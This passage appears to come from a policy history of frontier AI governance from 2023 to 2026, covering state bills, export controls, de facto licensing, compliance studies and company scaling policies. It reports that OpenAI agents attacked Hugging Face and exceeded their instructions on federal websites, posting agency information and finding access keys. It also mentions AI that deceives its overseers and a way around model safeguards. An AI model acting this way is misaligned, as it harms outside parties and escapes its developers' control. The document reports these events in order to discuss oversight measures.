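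Nvidia firmly opposed building controls into chips. In an August 2025 post called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", it argued that hackers would exploit such features. Muehlhauser had recognized part of this problem and suggested power switches with no network connection as a precaution.

### Liability and California's SB 1047

A company can compensate the victims of an accident, but it cannot set other companies' legal liability. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, and they wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.

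In 2024 the California legislature went further. Its bill SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It included milder versions of several ideas that had been missing from the July commitments:

| Subject | What SB 1047 would have required |
|---|---|
| Release | No release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties |
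| Audits | A yearly audit by an outsider, starting in 2026 |
| Incidents | A report to the state within 72 hours |
| Liability | Lawsuits by the state attorney general if a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat |
| Compute | Identity checks on customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model |
| Shutdown | The ability to stop the training and use of any covered model under the developer's control |

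OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though all three had signed the July commitments. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security when smaller models could be just as dangerous. These objections applied to the moderates' whole approach to thresholds.

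Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found the same pattern in other states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

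A bipartisan House discussion draft is similarly modest. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework, publish a report before deploying each new frontier model, and report accidents to a federal office. Muehlhauser had proposed incident reports to a regulator in April 2023, so at least this idea was only delayed.

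Liability has made less progress. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 to let people sue AI developers under product liability law. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal regulation under which a company that followed the rules could still be liable under state law. This could be fairly costly for Anthropic, which is a likely defendant. Tyler Cowen objected in 2023 to making developers liable for harm from a general-purpose technology, and no federal statute has yet made them liable for it.

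### The antitrust exemption

The companies could not exempt themselves from antitrust law. Just Security reported that employees of leading developers often said in private that their lawyers' fear of this law was a central reason the companies did not work together more on security. The problem worsened in late 2024, when the two American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

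In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would create an exemption allowing companies to share information about certain dangers and to agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI. The dangers include weapons, theft by foreign powers, AI that evades its overseers, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to one of the other dangers.

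Two companies might fear that their next models could deceive the people monitoring them, and want to stop training for two months. Under the bill, they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a secret written notice describing the danger and the extent of the pause. If a customer later sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for almost no other purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to block the pause, but would have to show that it was likely to increase the danger overall, perhaps because a less careful competitor would overtake them.

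This covers agreements to slow down, so it goes beyond the narrow exemption for safety and security work that Muehlhauser had described. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the House version, lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors.

Opposition grew quickly after that. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of already coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request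 "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Some critics of large technology companies agreed with the administration. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse and suggested another way to organise safety talks. The dispute was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether competitors who slowed down for safety needed any special protection.

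The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to release fewer products looks the same from outside whether the motive is safety or profit. The bill therefore puts the burden of proof on the companies. But that may discourage them from using the exemption, since they would not know whether it protected them until a court ruled.

### The White House order of June 2026

Licensing returned because of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House then prepared an order under which companies could voluntarily let security agencies test their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order.

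Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied him. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had compared the plan to the approval of new medicines, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him.

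Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

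### Export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company received it at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and disabled both models for everyone that night.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's best guess was that it rested on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never applied one so broadly.

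Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen this method find only a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process.

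Some observers suspected a different motive. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Others blamed Anthropic. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

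The export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that a "license is no longer required" to export the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

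### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Its best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen the government issue an order to a competitor.

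The 2026 review framework, which officials finished in August, differs in important ways from the licences that moderates proposed. It is classified, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had listed what a developer would need to do to qualify. It also excludes models that anyone can download, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). Moderates had generally considered such models harder to control.

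"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of the government's power over a few large companies, but the system lacks much of what would make a licence useful for safety. Developers cannot plan to meet a standard they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials refused a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. The Center for American Progress thought the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review.

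### Powers to shut down a model

Companies could have promised in 2023 to install emergency switches in their data centres, but they could not have given a government the right to use them. The June order showed that officials already had a crude version of this right, which some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". The order worked only because Anthropic obeyed and could not easily separate foreigners from Americans. It also did not stop training, whereas Muehlhauser had wanted a way to halt both training and whole computing clusters.

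By late summer, members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and a Frontier Act. The Center for American Progress described both as early attempts to deal with some of the problems the June events had exposed.

The companies disagreed about how much power to give the government. In June, OpenAI published a plan for a federal evaluator that would test models but could not block their release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that an agency might be able to ban new releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first, or be limited to acting on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk.

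Anthropic's proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, but the financial test would exclude most small developers.

### Old proposals or new security worries

The two presidents' orders are similar enough to raise the question of whether the second descends from the first:

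| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a public compute threshold | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| What companies do | Must report training, security and test results | May offer early access |
| Main dangers | Weapons, hacking and loss of human control | Hacking |
| Who runs it | Mainly the Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and the agency for civilian cybersecurity |

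The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, but described a shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* highlighted the move away from compute thresholds, the most recognisable part of the moderates' design.

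The timing also suggests that new security worries were the main cause. The Trump administration had repealed Biden's order and the export rule for models, and it changed course only after Mythos. On the day the controls on Anthropic ended, the CIA director compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. An official who had never read Muehlhauser could have chosen export controls, since the Commerce Department already used them on chips.

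Through Anthropic, the moderates probably had an indirect influence on what officials knew, but not on the powers they chose. Officials learned what Mythos could do because Anthropic had tested it for dangerous capabilities and then withheld it, which is roughly what responsible scaling policies were meant to make companies do. Without that practice, the government might have found out later, or from an attack.

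The origins of Anthropic's own proposals are much clearer. They cover loss of control and automated AI research as well as weapons and hacking, and they include outside evaluators, incident reports and conditions for stopping a release. Moderates had argued for nearly all of this in 2023.

Several documents could settle whether AI safety writing influenced the White House measures. Early drafts of the June order would show whether officials started from Biden's text or from an agency's plan for cyber defence. The letter to Anthropic would show what danger the Commerce Department had in mind. The classified tests would be especially informative. If they cover only hacking, security worries are enough to explain the measures, but if they also check whether a model can copy itself or deceive its overseers, someone involved had probably read the safety literature.

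## Whether companies kept the promises, October 2023 to December 2026

Neither government set up a system to check whether companies followed the July commitments or the British list. Researchers tried to check using what the companies published, which is better evidence of what a company says it does than of what it does.

### Grading the answers to the British request

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' answers to Donelan's request with the 42 practices in the British list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published the results. Fifteen researchers, including specialists in alignment, regulation and forecasting, gave each company 2 points for every practice it met, 1 for every practice it might have met and 0 for the rest. At least two people checked each score.

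| Company | Share of the 84 points | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training data, because it seems to have thought the question was about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling, because its policy was not ready |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling, because it only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling, because its policy was not ready |
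| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security and prevention of misuse |

None of the six answers met the practice on preparing for the worst cases of misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice on safety research, though the reviewers suspected that officials had worded it too vaguely.

A high grade shows that a company's answer matched the government's list. A company could have earned points for describing a practice it never carried out, or lost them for omitting one it did. Officials had also called the list a menu, so a low grade might reflect a deliberate choice. Meta lost points partly because it published its model weights, which makes many of the British practices on misuse impossible.

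The reviewers gave every practice the same weight. A company that met none of the seven practices on capability scaling but all of the other 35 would have scored 83 per cent, slightly more than Anthropic, the only company that had published a scaling policy. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and released their spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

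In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the July commitments in more detail. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

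The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises suited the first group's businesses better. If so, companies earned some of their points for things they would have done anyway. Nobody had scored the same companies before July 2023, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did.

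The researchers scored each company's main model, even if the scope clause in the July text might have exempted it. Microsoft, for example, lost a point because its report on Phi-4, a fairly small model, had no results on chemical, biological or nuclear dangers.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all five subjects in the first commitment. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, and Microsoft's published testing framework did not include this test. Companies that weren't already worried about self-replication seem to have been slow to adopt it. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies with a formal arrangement for sharing unpublished information with the US government, which let the American AI Safety Institute examine their new models.

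### Why a zero may mean silence

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues divided this commitment into three indicators: whether the company described its security for the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

| Company | Security for weights | Insider programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
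| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Ten other companies | No | No | No | 0% |

The sixteenth company, Palantir, is hard to score because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models. The study's summary counts it as a zero, which makes eleven zeros and an average of 17 per cent. The detailed tables give it full marks by default, which makes ten zeros and an average of 23 per cent. The lower figure better reflects what companies had shown, since Palantir had shown nothing.

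Google earned no point for security because it had published nothing about how it protected the weights of its Gemini models, though it almost certainly does protect them. IBM and Nvidia offered relevant security services to customers but did not clearly state that they used these services for their own models. Meta said that it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers did not give credit for intentions.

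Anthropic lost a point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically mention model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan to give staff only temporary access to the weights, with as few permissions as possible. But Anthropic called the plan non-binding, so the plan would not have been clear evidence either.

A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate public proof. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports. A detailed account of their security could also help a thief. Wang and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

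Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images and got full marks automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment. Labels are easy for outsiders to see, and the large companies were already working on a shared standard for them.

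### The Seoul commitments

The July commitments had no thresholds and no promise to stop. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to both at an AI summit in Seoul. They included all seven July signatories, along with companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The UK government had added more companies to the list by February 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. The opening restates all eight July promises more briefly, and the rest is mostly about conditional scaling. Each company would decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, and describe how it would keep the risk below it. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Companies also had to publish their safety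 frameworks before the next summit, in France.

This was much stronger than the British list's suggestion that companies prepare for a pause. The phrase "responsible capability scaling" was gone, but its main elements remained, including the idea that others should be able to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. The broader British definition of frontier AI also remained.

The promise had two large gaps. Each company set its own thresholds, with government advice only "as appropriate", so it could choose ones it did not expect to reach. It could also change its approach if it published its reasons.

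By then, several companies had frameworks of this kind. Anthropic later wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own, and took some credit for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is better evidence of where the idea came from because OpenAI is a competitor. It states that the company's approach draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies "first introduced by METR".

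### From company policy to law

Governments then began to require such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and rules under the EU's AI Act. Both the Centre and Anthropic had promoted such policies and might exaggerate their effect, but the legal requirements closely resemble the policies.

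SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks and to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights", a phrase the White House had used in July 2023. The RAISE Act requires a similar framework for catastrophic risks. The European code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, refers to "systemic" risks and to unreleased model "parameters", another name for weights.

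The European code keeps more of the conditional promise than the state laws do. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. SB 53 lets a company decide what to do at each threshold, but California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The possibility of a fine makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

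OpenAI and Anthropic now write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) explained that its governance framework shows how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework as well as its scaling policy. Separate documents may be sensible because the laws differ and change, but they may also leave a company's most ambitious promises in the document that regulators are least able to enforce.

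### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in several steps. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped requiring tests to give warning at about one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, because it could not reliably predict that margin. It made self-replication a reason for more tests instead of an automatic trigger for stronger protections.

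In the same month, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, it had left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered. Weak tests can make a dangerous model look harmless, though Anthropic thought the risk was low.

The policy did lead Anthropic to introduce its level 3 protections in May 2025, including systems that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It took this step as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. But in the same month it changed the security standard so that level 3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger was large numbers of users getting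 around its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The company abandoned this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but the tests did not prove that the danger was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial was over.

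The second reason was that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would lead governments to act, but federal action had been slow. The third was that one company alone might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. Researchers at RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

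An executive put the commercial argument more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Soares had raised a similar problem in 2023 and concluded that governments should stop everyone. Anthropic instead decided that it should not promise to stop alone.

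Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The thresholds and strict protections are now mainly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors at that level can show that their models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

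Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can replace all its researchers, but cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. A less careful rival is three months behind. Anthropic does not have a secure lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. It could continue, though it would have to publish a report explaining its reasons. If its argument depended heavily on the danger from rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

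METR's 2023 exception for this situation was meant only as a last resort. Under the new policy, Anthropic must describe its lobbying if it relies on such an argument, but it does not have to show that it tried everything else first.

The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. Anthropic can reply that the Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they explained why, and it did so at some length. It also clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But the company would then be deciding whether to pause when commercial pressure was greatest, which is why moderates had wanted promises in advance.

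Anthropic even revised its threshold for a "highly capable" model, in April and again in July 2026. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81, which is two years' growth in one. Under the July version, doubling progress does not count if progress would otherwise have slowed so much that the overall rate stayed the same.

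### OpenAI pauses twice

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its AI development for two weeks to improve its protections, after judging that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing at that point. This is the clearest known case of a leading company doing what Karnofsky and METR had promoted, which was to set a risk threshold in advance and pause when a model reached it.

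It isn't a clean test of the idea, because the announcement came shortly after a scandal. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters that the attack had made the new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

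Some of the work stayed on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many jobs could not restart until OpenAI had moved them to more secure computers, starting with safety research. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' tool use, and aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding a possible problem.

At the same time, OpenAI had come to consider the framework that required the pause, most of which it wrote in December 2023, out of date for models that could hack by themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

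OpenAI's second pause, in September, followed incidents rather than a test result. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. In another, they found keys that software developers use to get data from the Department of Education. OpenAI did not think the agents had disclosed anything secret, but it warned the agencies.

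OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again. No outside body had to agree that the safeguards were good enough. That week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

In October 2026 OpenAI stopped giving frontier models any internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). Shevlane and colleagues had suggested controlling risky models' internet access in May 2023, and Yglesias had complained earlier that AI laboratories did not disconnect their computers from the internet. OpenAI adopted the measure more than three years later, after the behavior of its own agents had shown why it might be needed.

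### Outside testers and reviewers

Companies have kept the promise of outside testing better than the promise to pause. ARC never had access to the final version of GPT-4 in 2023, but Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the US AI Safety Institute new models before and after release.

The current version of Anthropic's scaling policy also provides for outside reviews of the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic lets reviewers see nearly everything it removes from the public version and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the report or the company freely as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

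These arrangements go well beyond the July commitments, which only required companies to draw on independent experts. An assessor working inside a company can examine its security and unreleased models, which the researchers who graded public documents could not do. But unlike bank examiners, the assessors have no legal power. The companies invited them and could presumably end the arrangement.

Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone there. In 2023, critics had complained about such ties between funders, researchers and companies. A full review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote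 that its models did not yet require a full review, though it was running pilots.

### OpenAI's federal proposal

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a legal basis for outside testing. Its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, cites the White House commitments, the laws in California and New York, and a similar one in Illinois as foundations on which Congress could build. But OpenAI also argues there that the country needs more than voluntary promises, as METR and many moderates had said in 2023.

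OpenAI wants companies to use "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights", almost the same wording as the promise seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. The protections would become a legal duty, but the duty still would not cover weights that a company chooses to publish.

Other parts are closer to Muehlhauser's list than to the July commitments. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and report serious incidents. They would also have to test for loss of control and misalignment, neither of which the July text mentions. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had been through a recognised safety evaluation.

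Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the government did not finish in time, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. If Congress adopted the proposal, it would also override state laws on the same risks, including any stricter ones.
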